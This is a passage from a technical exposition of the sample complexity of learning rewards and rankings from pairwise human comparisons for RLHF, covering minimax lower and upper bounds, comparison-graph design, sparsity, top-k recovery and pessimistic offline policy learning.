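For Bradley-Terry we can get a much better constant from Assouad's lemma. Take the corners of a cube of side $a$ in the coordinates $u$. Neighbouring corners have a KL divergence of at most $na^2/8$, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation is at most $a\sqrt n/4$. The lemma gives

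$$R_n\ \ge\ (d-1)\,\frac{a^2}4\Bigl(1-\frac{a\sqrt n}4\Bigr),$$

and the best side, $a=8/(3\sqrt n)$, gives $R_n\ge\frac{16}{27}\cdot\frac{d-1}n\approx0.59\,\frac{d-1}n$. This is nearly 30,000 times the bound from the constants in the Fano proof at $B=\sigma=1$ and large $d$.

The upper bound comes from maximum likelihood, which picks the scores in the class that make the observed choices most probable. The log-likelihood is concave, and its curvature along each measured gap is at least some $\gamma>0$. At the true scores its slope would be zero without noise, and each of the $d-1$ free directions adds noise of order $1/n$ to the squared slope. Dividing the slope by the curvature bounds the error. Shah and colleagues obtain $\zeta^2\sigma^2d/(\gamma^2n)$ times a constant in the journal version, correcting the dependence on $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ in the earlier one. For Bradley-Terry with $\sigma=1$,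 the same argument with explicit constants gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_L^2\ \le\ \frac{d-1}{4\gamma^2n},\qquad\gamma=F(2B)\bigl(1-F(2B)\bigr).$$

At $B=1$, $\gamma=0.105$ (the journal version prints 0.25) and the bound is $22.7(d-1)/n$.

Suppose people compare every pair of 100 answers equally often, $B=1$, and we want an average squared error of 0.01 in the gaps. Any method needs at least about 5,900 comparisons, and maximum likelihood needs at most about 225,000. If all the scores are nearly equal, the error of maximum likelihood for large $n$ is close to $4(d-1)/n$, so about 39,600 comparisons are enough. With the constants from the Fano proof, the lower bound is less than one comparison.

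Shah and colleagues also let people pick the best of $m$ answers instead of the better of two. For fixed $m$, the rate is still $d/n$, and only the constants depend on $m$.

### Lopsided comparisons

The formula for the KL divergence also shows that comparisons are less informative when the gap is large. Changing a gap $g$ by a small amount $h$ produces a divergence of about $\frac12F(g)(1-F(g))h^2$. The factor $F(g)(1-F(g))$ is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.0066 at 5. A label at a gap of 5 carries about 1/38 as much information about the gap as a label at 0, because the better answer wins 99.3% of the time and the label is almost always the one we expected.

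Distinguishing a reward gap of 0 from a gap of 0.2 with a 5% error rate takes at least 323 comparisons, by the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality. Distinguishing a gap of 5 from a gap of 5.2 takes at least about 12,900, because the better answer's probability of winning rises only from 99.33% to 99.45%.

This is why the risk depends on $B$, which limits gaps to $2B$. Shah and colleagues prove that the minimax error becomes infinite if $B$ can be arbitrarily large, and a two-point example shows why. Suppose answer $a$ leads answer $b$ by either 10 or 20, and people compare them 1,000 times. Answer $a$ wins every comparison with probability 95.6% in the first case and almost certainly in the second, so the total variation between the two cases is 0.044. With $\varepsilon=5$, the lower bound $\varepsilon^2(1-\mathrm{TV})$ on the squared error in estimating the gap is 23.9. Replacing 20 by 1,000 makes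 the bound thousands of times larger, but the two cases are almost no easier to distinguish from the data.

When $B$ rises from 1 to 2.5, $\zeta$ rises from 2.38 to 37.6 and the general lower bound $c\sigma^2d/(\zeta n)$ falls by a factor of 16, although the minimax risk cannot fall when the class of rewards grows. The Bradley-Terry bound, with $\frac18$ in place of $\zeta$, doesn't fall as $B$ rises, but it doesn't grow either, because its instances have small gaps. Showing that the risk grows with $B$ requires instances with lopsided comparisons. If people only compare strong answers with weak ones, about 5 points apart, any method needs roughly 38 times as many comparisons as it would for answers of nearly equal quality.

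### Which pairs to compare

The data semi-norm counts only errors in the measured gaps. If we want every score to be accurate, the natural loss is the squared Euclidean error $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_2^2$, which depends on the comparison graph. Along an eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the information in the measured gaps is proportional to $\lambda$, so the variance of the error is proportional to $1/(\lambda n)$. For Bradley-Terry with nearly equal scores and large $n$, the total squared error of maximum likelihood is about $4\,\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)/n$.

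Every $x_ix_i^\top$ has trace 2, so the $d-1$ positive eigenvalues of $L$ always add up to 2. The sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal, which gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)\ \ge\ \frac{(d-1)^2}2 .$$

No choice of pairs can therefore do better than order $d^2/n$. Each answer appears in only $2n/d$ comparisons on average, so each of the $d$ scores has a variance of order $d/n$, which also gives a total of order $d^2/n$. Comparing every pair equally often makes the eigenvalues equal.

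A path, where people compare answer 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on, does much worse. The estimated gap between the first and last answers is the sum of $d-1$ estimated gaps, so their errors accumulate. The trace for a path is $(d-1)(d^2-1)/6$, which is of order $d^3$. The next table gives the number of comparisons needed for an average squared error of 0.01 per score, with 100 nearly equal answers and the comparisons spread evenly over each graph.

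| Graph on 100 answers | $\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)$ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| Star: one answer against all others | 9,703 | 38,800 |
| Barbell: two groups of 50 joined by one pair | 68,481 | 274,000 |
| Path | 164,984 | 660,000 |

Shah and colleagues use a second Fano packing to prove the $d^2/n$ lower bound for all graphs, and they show that the complete graph and the star achieve this rate. Expanders, which are sparse but well-connected graphs, also achieve it. Shah and colleagues recommend an expander when comparisons are limited, because comparing every pair of 100 answers even once takes 4,950 comparisons. For the path, their bounds place the rate between order $d^3/n$ and order $d^4/n$. They conjecture that the true rate is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)/n$, which would be of order $d^3/n$ for the path, and they prove this formula for the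 case where people report each gap as a number with Gaussian noise.

Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later improved the lower bounds and confirmed one direction of the conjecture. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) had already related the Euclidean rate to the eigenvalues of the comparison graph's Laplacian. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, reach a similar conclusion by treating the graph as an electrical network. With many comparisons per pair, the relative error of their algorithm scales with the square root of the network's resistance, and their lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors.

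In simulations with Thurstone data, Shah and colleagues draw pairs at random from all possible pairs. The squared error falls like $1/n$, and when it is divided by $d^2$, the curves for different $d$ converge to a single curve. They then compare several graphs, generating the scores in six ways, four of which imitate the hard instances for a particular graph. The complete graph and the star have the lowest errors, which stay of order $d^2/n$ even on the scores designed to be hardest for them. The path and the barbell have the highest errors.

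They also tested five graphs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. In each experiment, they randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of the graphs and estimated the scores from the answers of five workers at a time. The complete graph did best overall and the path worst. This supports the ranking of the graphs but not the exact powers of $d$, because each task used only one set of items and so cannot show how the error grows with $d$.

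### Comparisons or numeric ratings

With $n$ numeric ratings spread evenly over $d$ answers, each answer's average rating has variance $\sigma_c^2d/n$, where $\sigma_c^2$ is the noise variance of one rating. The total squared error is $\sigma_c^2d^2/n$, which scales in the same way as the error from evenly spread comparisons. (The proposition in Shah and colleagues gives $d/n$ for both, which is the error per answer.) Whether ratings or comparisons are better therefore depends on $\sigma$, $\sigma_c$ and $B$, not on the number of answers or judgements, even though a numeric rating seems to contain more information than a choice between two answers.

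The theorem doesn't locate the boundary because its upper and lower bounds contain unspecified constants. For a wide range of noise levels, it therefore doesn't determine which method is more accurate. We can calculate the boundary in a simple case. Suppose two answers are nearly equal in quality, and the noise on each perceived score in Thurstone's model is the same as in a rating. Then $\sigma^2=2\sigma_c^2$, and for large $n$ comparisons have $\pi/2\approx1.57$ times the error of the same number of ratings.

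But people may not compare in this way. If they did, converting their ratings into comparisons would give comparisons as good as those collected directly. Shah and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk with seven tasks and 100 workers per task, randomly assigning each worker to give ratings or comparisons.

| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong after converting ratings | Median time, comparing / rating |
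|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Advertising tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their figures measure disagreement between workers. Direct comparisons were less noisy on six of the seven tasks and faster on all seven. The differences were smallest for spelling and tag-lines, the two tasks closest to judging a language model's writing.

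The method with less noise per label does not necessarily give more accurate scores. With labels from five workers at a time, comparisons gave a mean squared error per item of 0.168 for city distances, against 0.330 for ratings. For piano notes, the errors were 0.444 for comparisons and 0.508 for ratings. For spelling, ratings had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three tasks, but recovering an order is a different problem with its own bounds.

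### When only a few features matter

So far every answer has had its own score. When the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(a)$ for known features $\phi$, answers share the parameters $\theta$, so comparing two answers also gives information about others. *Ranking with Features* (Saha and Rajkumar, 2018) studies Bradley-Terry comparisons in this setting. In favourable cases, the number of pairs needed grows like $\alpha\log\alpha$ instead of with the total number of answers, where $\alpha$ is the number of answers whose features generate all the others.

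The semi-norm argument carries over if $x_i$ is the difference between the two feature vectors and the Gram matrix $G=\frac1n\sum_ix_ix_i^\top$ replaces $L$. The rate is $d/n$ again, where $d$ now counts features. For language models $d$ is in the thousands, and Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, ask what happens if only $k$ of the features affect the reward and the learner doesn't know which. They find that the minimax rate falls to

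$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}n .$$

With $d=2{,}048$ and $k=92$, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 286, so the rate is roughly one seventh of $d/n$. The scaling is the same as for Gaussian readings of sparse scores.

Yao and colleagues prove their lower bound using a sparse version of the Varshamov-Gilbert set. For $k\le d/8$, there are $M$ binary vectors of length $d$ with exactly $k$ ones, any two of which differ in at least $k/2$ places, where $\log M\ge\frac k8\log(1+\frac d{2k})$. They scale these vectors so that the KL divergence is at most a quarter of $\log M$, and Fano's inequality then gives the rate.

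The printed proof has a gap because it reuses the change of coordinates from the dense case. Rotating a vector with $k$ non-zero entries usually makes most of its entries non-zero, so the resulting rewards are sparse in the features only if $G$ is diagonal. When $G$ is well behaved, the argument can be repaired by leaving out the rotation and using the sparse vectors themselves as rewards. The bound then weakens by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of $v^\top Gv/\|v\|_2^2$ over vectors with at most $2k$ non-zero entries.

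One of the constants is also wrong. The paper defines $\zeta$ with a squared derivative, and for Bradley-Terry with gaps of at most 1 and $\sigma=1$ its formula gives

$$\zeta=\frac{F'(0)^2}{F(1)(1-F(1))}=\frac{0.0625}{0.1966}\approx0.32,$$

while the paper prints 1.99. The printed Thurstone value, 1.19, is correct. Since $\zeta$ is in the denominator, the correction makes the Bradley-Terry lower bound about six times stronger.

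Maximum likelihood restricted to rewards with at most $k$ non-zero entries achieves a matching upper bound, but it requires searching through all sets of $k$ features. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\theta$. Its error is of order $k\log d/n$ if no small set of features can be nearly reproduced from the others, and of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ without that condition.

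These rates can't yet be used to set labelling budgets. For the example with 92 relevant features and a squared error of 0.01 in the gaps, the lower bound is 71 comparisons. The upper bound for the exhaustive search, with Yao and colleagues' published constants and $\delta=0.05$, is about 37 million. Ordinary maximum likelihood on all 2,048 features needs only about a million, so at this size the theorem doesn't guarantee that using sparsity helps.

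In one experiment, Yao and colleagues freeze the language model Llama-3.2-1B and train only a linear reward on its 2,048 output features, which is close to the setting of the theory. They set the penalty in advance to $0.5/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and report that it raises test accuracy by at least 3% on two preference datasets, rm-static and SHP. On rm-static, the penalised reward uses about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. Using so few features does not establish that the true reward is sparse, because the penalty forces weights to zero and weakens as $n$ grows.

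Training the whole model and penalising only its last layer gives smaller gains. Accuracy rises from 66.8% to 67.7% for Llama-3.2-1B on rm-static and from 64.4% to 65.5% on SHP. Across three models and both datasets, the gains are between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. The reported figure is the best average among about a dozen penalty strengths, while the baseline had only one setting, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of several noisy results.

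### Assumptions behind the rates

Yao and colleagues assume a linear reward with known features, but engineers doing RLHF often train the features as well. The lower bounds still hold in that case, since a learner who doesn't know the features can do no better than one who does. However, the upper bounds no longer apply, because they account for only the $d$ weights of the last layer.

Both kinds of bound depend on the noise model. If half of the users strongly prefer answer $a$ and the other half strongly prefer $b$, a single Bradley-Terry reward fits their votes with a reward gap of zero, just as if everyone were indifferent. More votes make the estimate of that gap more precise but don't reveal the disagreement. Shah and colleagues warn that a wrong model can also change which comparison graph works best on real data.

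The theorems also assume that the pairs are fixed before any judgments are collected. A learner who chooses pairs as the judgments come in still gets at most $\frac18(s-t)^2$ nats per comparison, but can move away from lopsided pairs once their outcome is clear. A small error in the data semi-norm is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate for answers outside the comparisons, which matters when a policy later chooses among those answers.

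## Recovering a ranking or the best items

Someone who samples 100 answers from a language model and wants to keep the best ten only needs to identify those ten, not estimate their scores. The $d/n$ rate for scores doesn't determine how hard that is. In the earlier example, 19,600 comparisons spread over every pair of 100 nearly equal answers gave an average squared error of 0.01, so a typical score was off by 0.1. That is accurate enough to easily separate the tenth-best and eleventh-best answers if their scores differ by 1, but if they differ by 0.02, the estimated scores put them in the wrong order about 44% of the time.

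An estimate with 99 exact scores and the eleventh-best answer's score too high by 1 also has an average squared error of 0.01, but it may pick the wrong ten every time. *Spectral MLE* (Chen and Suh, 2015) therefore measures difficulty by the gap between the scores of the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th best answers, where $k$ is the number we want to keep.

### Swapping one answer

In the hard instances, the top $k$ of $d$ answers have score $g$ and all the others have score 0. People compare every pair $m$ times, for a total of $n=m\,d(d-1)/2$ comparisons. Swapping the scores of one answer $a$ in the top $k$ and one answer $b$ outside it gives a second reward with a different top set, so no output is right under both.

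The swap reverses the gap between $a$ and $b$, which contributes $g\tanh(g/2)$ to the KL divergence for each comparison of that pair. For any third answer $c$, the swap also changes the gap between $a$ and $c$ and the gap between $b$ and $c$, each by $g$. One comparison of each contributes $\frac g2\tanh(g/2)$ in total. There are $d-2$ such answers, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=m\Bigl(1+\frac{d-2}2\Bigr)g\tanh\frac g2=\frac{n}{d-1}\,g\tanh\frac g2\ \le\ \frac{n\,g^2}{2(d-1)} .$$

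The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality then gives the two-point bound

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{d-1}{g\tanh(g/2)}\log\frac1{4\delta}\ \ge\ \frac{2(d-1)}{g^2}\log\frac1{4\delta}.$$

This is the $1/g^2$ cost of telling two answers apart, multiplied by $d-1$ because most comparisons involve neither of them.

For Fano's method, we keep $k-1$ of the top answers fixed and let any of the other $d-k+1$ answers take the last place. Any two of these instances still differ by one swap, so the KL divergence stays the same while the number of instances grows, and

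$$n\ \ge\ \frac{d-1}{g\tanh(g/2)}\bigl[(1-\delta)\log(d-k+1)-\log2\bigr].$$

The logarithm appears because the answer in last place in the top set has to score above every answer outside it, including the one with the most favorable noise. We can roughly double this bound by comparing each instance with an auxiliary reward under which no answer takes the last place. This reward differs from each instance in the score of one answer, while two instances differ in the scores of two, so the KL divergence is halved.

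With $g=0.2$, so that a top answer beats an outsider 55% of the time, and $\delta=0.05$, the bounds are:

| Comparisons | Top 3 of 10 | Top 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two points | 727 | 7,990 |
| Fano, largest pairwise KL | 579 | 17,800 |
| Fano, auxiliary reward | 1,290 | 36,100 |
| Enough when ranking by number of wins | about 7,200 | about 148,000 |

The last row uses a normal approximation and applies only to rewards with these two score levels.

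### Bounds for Bradley-Terry comparisons

Chen and Suh use this family of swaps for their lower bound. They replace the scores with positive weights $w_a=e^{\theta_a}$ and define the gap as $\Delta_k=(w_{(k)}-w_{(k+1)})/w_{\max}$, where $w_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest weight. Each pair enters the comparison graph with probability $p$, and people compare each pair in the graph $L$ times. If the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest stays bounded, recovering the top $k$ requires $L$ to be of order

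$$\frac{\log d}{d\,p\,\Delta_k^2},$$

and this order is also enough. In total that is of order $d\log d/\Delta_k^2$ comparisons. The constants are loose: for the top 10 of 100 in the table, their lower bound is only about 800.

Their upper bound comes from an algorithm designed to make every score accurate, not just the average one. It starts with Rank Centrality, which sets up a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners and scores each answer by how often the walk visits it. The algorithm then re-estimates each score by maximum likelihood with the others held fixed, and replaces the old value only if the new one is far from it, which corrects the few scores that Rank Centrality got badly wrong. This correction may be unnecessary, because according to Liu, Fang and Lu (2021), in *Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems*, Jang and colleagues showed in 2016 that Rank Centrality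 alone reaches the optimal order. Liu, Fang and Lu also prove that below a gap of order $\sqrt{\log d/(dpL)}$, any procedure for testing which answers belong in the top $k$ will, in some cases, make at least one error with probability close to 1.

### Counting wins without Bradley-Terry

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, drop the reward altogether. Answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with some probability $p_{ab}$, and the only requirement is that $p_{ab}+p_{ba}=1$. They rank answers by

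$$\tau_a=\frac1d\sum_b p_{ab},\qquad p_{aa}=\tfrac12,$$

the probability of beating a randomly chosen answer. Under Bradley-Terry this gives the same order as the scores. The gap $\Delta_k$ is now the difference between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest values of $\tau$. Each pair gets $r$ chances to be compared, each with probability $p$.

Their algorithm counts how many comparisons each answer won and keeps the $k$ answers with the most wins. It fails with probability at most $d^{-14}$ whenever

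$$\Delta_k\ \ge\ 8\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d\,p\,r}} .$$

If 8 is replaced by $\frac17$, every method fails with probability at least $\frac17$ on some set of probabilities with that gap. The two constants differ by a factor of 56, which means a factor of 3,136 in the number of comparisons. For the top 10 of 100 in the table, $\Delta_k=0.0498$. The theorem guarantees success after 5.9 million comparisons and rules out reliable recovery only below about 1,900. (The guarantee is for a failure probability of $10^{-28}$. Shah and Wainwright note that 4 in place of 8 still gives $d^{-2}$, which lowers the requirement to 1.5 million.)

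The lower bound uses the same swaps, all of which fit the Bradley-Terry model, so assuming that model can reduce the worst-case number of comparisons at a given $\Delta_k$ by at most a constant factor. Without this assumption, the guarantee also covers data that no single reward can explain, such as votes from two groups with opposite tastes.

When people compare every pair equally often, counting wins gives the same order as full Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood. If $W_a$ is the number of wins of answer $a$, the log-likelihood is

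$$\sum_a\theta_aW_a-m\sum_{a<b}\log\bigl(e^{\theta_a}+e^{\theta_b}\bigr).$$

Rearranging the scores among the answers doesn't change the second sum, so the likelihood is highest when the answers with more wins get the higher scores.

In Shah and Wainwright's simulations, with 500 items, every pair compared and $k=125$, counting recovered the top items in every trial under all five models, provided there were enough comparisons. Chen and Suh's algorithm did so under Bradley-Terry and Thurstone but often failed under the other three, one of which was Bradley-Terry except for a single item. Full maximum likelihood would have given the same order as counting here, so the failures come from Chen and Suh's algorithm and not from the Bradley-Terry assumption alone. Counting also did better on Mechanical Turk comparisons of city distances, piano notes and spelling mistakes, though with only 8 to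 16 items per task.

Without a reward, which answer is "best" depends on the other answers in the pool. Suppose $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ 60% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time. Then $\tau_b=0.60$ and $\tau_a=0.57$, so $b$ ranks first even though it usually loses to $a$. Removing $c$ reverses the order. Counting wins also requires a fair choice of opponents, because an answer compared mostly with weak ones wins more often than it would against the whole pool.

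Shah and Wainwright show that if up to $h$ of the $k$ chosen items may be wrong, the relevant gap is between ranks $k-h$ and $k+h+1$. For evenly spaced values of $\tau$, this gap is $2h+1$ times as large as the one between ranks $k$ and $k+1$, so allowing two mistakes cuts the number of comparisons in their guarantee by a factor of 25.

### The whole order

Recovering the whole order requires every pair of neighbours to be far enough apart. The gaps in Chen and Suh's model sum to at most 1, so the smallest of the $d-1$ gaps is at most $1/(d-1)$. Substituting this into $d\log d/\Delta^2$ gives a total of at least order $d^3\log d$. Shah and Wainwright reach the same order for their model with $d-1$ instances that each swap one pair of neighbours.

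For example, suppose 100 answers have Bradley-Terry scores spaced evenly from $-1$ to 1, so that neighbours differ by 0.0202. If people compare every pair once, swapping the scores of two neighbours produces a KL divergence of at most 0.0094. Applying Fano's method to the 99 possible swaps, with the original order as the auxiliary reward, shows that a 5% error rate requires at least 390 comparisons per pair, or 1.9 million in all. Ranking the answers by counting wins succeeds with about 12 million.

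Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a less strict loss, the number of pairs in the wrong order. They find that the minimax rate under the Bradley-Terry model changes from polynomial to exponential as the signal-to-noise ratio grows.

The cubic growth comes from adjacent answers that are nearly indistinguishable. If the better of any two answers wins 60% of the time, however far apart they are in the order, a majority vote within each pair recovers the order of 100 answers from about 2.2 million comparisons. Ranking answers by their number of wins needs about 64 million, because adjacent answers have the same chance of beating every other answer and only their direct comparisons distinguish them. Counting wins is optimal for a given gap in $\tau$ but can be far from optimal when the probabilities have more structure.

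Complete rankings give a similar result to the majority votes. In the Mallows model, each person reports a complete ranking, and a ranking is less likely by a constant factor for every pair it orders incorrectly. Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model*, use Fano's inequality to show that finding the true order requires order $\log d$ rankings, and this many are also enough. Each ranking orders $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so these rankings contain order $d^2\log d$ pairwise outcomes in total.

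### Counting the possible orders

We can get a simpler bound by ignoring noise. $K$ answers have $K!$ possible orders, and a yes/no comparison supplies at most one bit, so any method needs at least $\log_2(K!)$ comparisons, which is of order $K\log K$. For $K=8$ there are 40,320 orders, so any method needs at least 16 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, note that standard sorting achieves this order by choosing each comparison based on earlier results. For $K=8$, inserting the answers one at a time by binary search takes at most 17 comparisons.

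Randomly drawn pairs are much less efficient, because many of their outcomes already follow from earlier ones. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, train language models on $K$ candidate solutions to each problem, which another language model scores numerically. They claim that randomly drawn pairs require order $K^2\log K$ comparisons per problem, and use this bound to argue that numeric scores are more efficient than binary preferences. Their proof starts from the $K!$ orders and then calculates how many random draws it takes to see all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs at least once.

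Seeing every pair is not necessary. If we know that $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, we don't need to compare $a$ with $c$. Only the $K-1$ pairs of neighbours in the true order are indispensable. Swapping two neighbours changes the outcome of no other comparison, so without a direct comparison the data are identical under both orders and the learner can only guess. Seeing all the neighbouring pairs is also enough, because they determine the rest. The expected number of draws, with repeats allowed, is therefore

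$$\frac{K(K-1)}2\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{K-1}\right)\approx\frac{K^2}2\log K .$$

The requirement to see every pair gives about $K^2\log K$, so the correction halves the leading term but leaves the order of growth unchanged.

| Noiseless comparisons of 8 answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from $\log_2(8!)$ | 16 |
| Random draws until the best answer is certain | 35 on average |
| Random draws until all 7 neighbouring pairs appear | 73 on average |
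| Random draws until all 28 pairs appear | 110 on average |

The factor of $\log K$ arises only because the same pair can be drawn more than once, and repeating a noiseless comparison adds no information. If we draw the 28 pairs in random order without repeats, the last neighbouring pair appears after 25.4 draws on average. The number of draws needed is then of order $K^2$, nearly all the pairs. Jamieson and Nowak prove that random pairs remain this inefficient even when the answers lie in a known low-dimensional space, where far fewer orders are possible.

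Mohsin and colleagues put the theoretical advantage of numeric scores at about 24 for $K=8$, which is $8\log_28$. The direct count gives 73 draws against 8 scores, a factor of about 9, assuming the scores are exact. In Mohsin and colleagues' experiments, a language model produces the scores, which have a correlation of 0.85 with solution quality. In the previous section, where both ratings and comparisons were noisy, their errors were of the same order.

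The argument also fails when the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, which Mohsin and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. We can then tell whether $a$ or $b$ is better from how often each beats a third answer, even if nobody compares them directly. This is why the $K-1$ pairs in the star graph are enough to recover all the scores.

Finally, their theorem concerns learning a reward whose policy has nearly optimal expected utility, but the proof requires the exact order of all $K$ answers. A policy that only has to pick the best answer can ignore the order of the rest. With noiseless comparisons, the best answer is certain once every other answer has lost at least once. For eight answers this takes 35 randomly drawn comparisons on average, and the number grows like $K^2$, without the logarithmic factor.

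## From a reward learned offline to a good policy

RLHF learns a reward in order to improve a language model. As Liu and colleagues describe, engineers start from a model fine-tuned on answers written by people. When they train it to score well under the learned reward, they subtract a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model, because training could otherwise exploit mistakes in the reward.

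The result is a policy $\hat\pi$, which picks a response $\hat\pi(s)$ to each prompt $s$. Its suboptimality is the true reward lost by following it instead of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_s\bigl[r_\theta(s,\pi^*(s))-r_\theta(s,\hat\pi(s))\bigr].$$

Overrating every response by the same amount doesn't increase this loss, but overrating one bad response can increase it by the whole gap in true reward between that response and the best one, even if people almost never saw the bad response in the comparisons.

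### A response that people rarely compared

Suppose answers $a$ and $b$ are better than all the others, and the gap $r(a)-r(b)$ is either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. The learner works offline, with $n$ comparisons and no chance to ask for more. Only a share $q$ of them involve $a$, always against $b$, and the rest have the same distribution in both cases. The KL divergence between the two datasets is then at most $qn\varepsilon^2/2$. A policy's losses in the two cases add up to at least $\varepsilon$, so Le Cam's method with Pinsker's inequality gives

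$$\text{worst-case suboptimality}\ \ge\ \frac\varepsilon2\Bigl(1-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{qn}}2\Bigr).$$

The bound is largest at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt{qn}$, where it equals $1/(4\sqrt{qn})$. With 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.0035 if half of them involve $a$ and 0.079 if only ten do. If none do, the bound is $\varepsilon/2$ for every $n$, and $\varepsilon$ can be as large as the class of rewards allows.

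The data semi-norm hardly registers the problem. With ten comparisons in 10,000, an error of 1 in the gap between $a$ and $b$ adds only 0.001 to the squared semi-norm. To bound the suboptimality we have to convert error in the directions that people measured into error in the direction that matters for the policy. For a linear reward with Gram matrix $G$ and any feature vector $u$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

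$$|(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top u|\ \le\ \|\hat\theta-\theta\|_G\cdot\|G^{-1/2}u\|_2 .$$

The last factor measures coverage and is larger when coverage is worse. In the example, $u$ is the direction of the gap between $a$ and $b$, and the factor is $1/\sqrt q$, or about 32 when $q=0.001$.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

A learner cannot tell whether a rarely compared response is excellent, but it can avoid policies that are good only if it is. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a pessimistic method for Bradley-Terry comparisons with known features. The method forms a confidence set of every $\theta$ within a certain distance of the maximum likelihood estimate in the data semi-norm. This set contains the true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method then values each policy under the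 reward in the set that is worst for that policy, and returns the policy with the highest value. In effect, it subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated reward, and the penalty is larger where the data are thin.

When $G$ is invertible, their guarantee is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac C\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}n}\ \cdot\ \bigl\|G^{-1/2}\bigl(\mathbb E_s\,\phi(s,\pi^*(s))-v\bigr)\bigr\|_2 ,$$

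where $C$ is a numerical constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $F(g)(1-F(g))$ over the gaps $g$ that the class allows. The vector $v$ can be anything, because subtracting the same vector from all features changes no reward difference. A poor choice can make the coverage factor look far worse than it is, so Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

To see why only the best policy's coverage appears, let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its pessimistic value, both measured relative to $v$. Then

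$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\bigl[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\bigr]+\bigl[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\bigr]+\bigl[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\bigr].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$, and the last is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true reward. That leaves the first bracket, the amount by which pessimism undervalues $\pi^*$, which is at most twice the radius of the set times the coverage factor of $\pi^*$. The guarantee is therefore no weaker when the data contain no useful information about many bad responses.

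The plain method, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, has no such protection. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example that has one prompt, four responses and rewards $\theta_1\phi_1+\theta_2\phi_2$, where the true weights are $\theta_1=-1$ and $\theta_2=0.1$.

| Response | Features $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | $-0.9$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | $-1$ |
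| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

People compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and $a_2$ with $a_3$ once. Only this one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ gives evidence about $\theta_1$. The worse response, $a_2$, wins it with probability 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood almost always makes $\theta_1$ positive, so the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and gets a reward at least 1 lower than that of $a_4$.

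Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. Their proof assumes $n>500$, but calculating the constrained maximum for smaller $n$ confirms the claim and raises the constant to 0.26. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ here. The data include no comparisons with $a_4$, but its reward exceeds that of $a_3$ by $\theta_2$. This is also the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so it can be estimated from $n-1$ comparisons.

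The failure depends on only one comparison informing $\theta_1$, however large $n$ grows. If a fixed share of the comparisons informed it, even 1%, the greedy policy's loss would also vanish as $n$ grows. The example shows that coverage of the best policy alone is not enough to guarantee that the greedy method performs well. Zhu and colleagues see the same mechanism behind over-optimisation, in which further training against a learned reward lowers the true one. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model as a practical form of pessimism.

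### The matching lower bound

No method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor when the coverage factor is at most $\Lambda\ge2$. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

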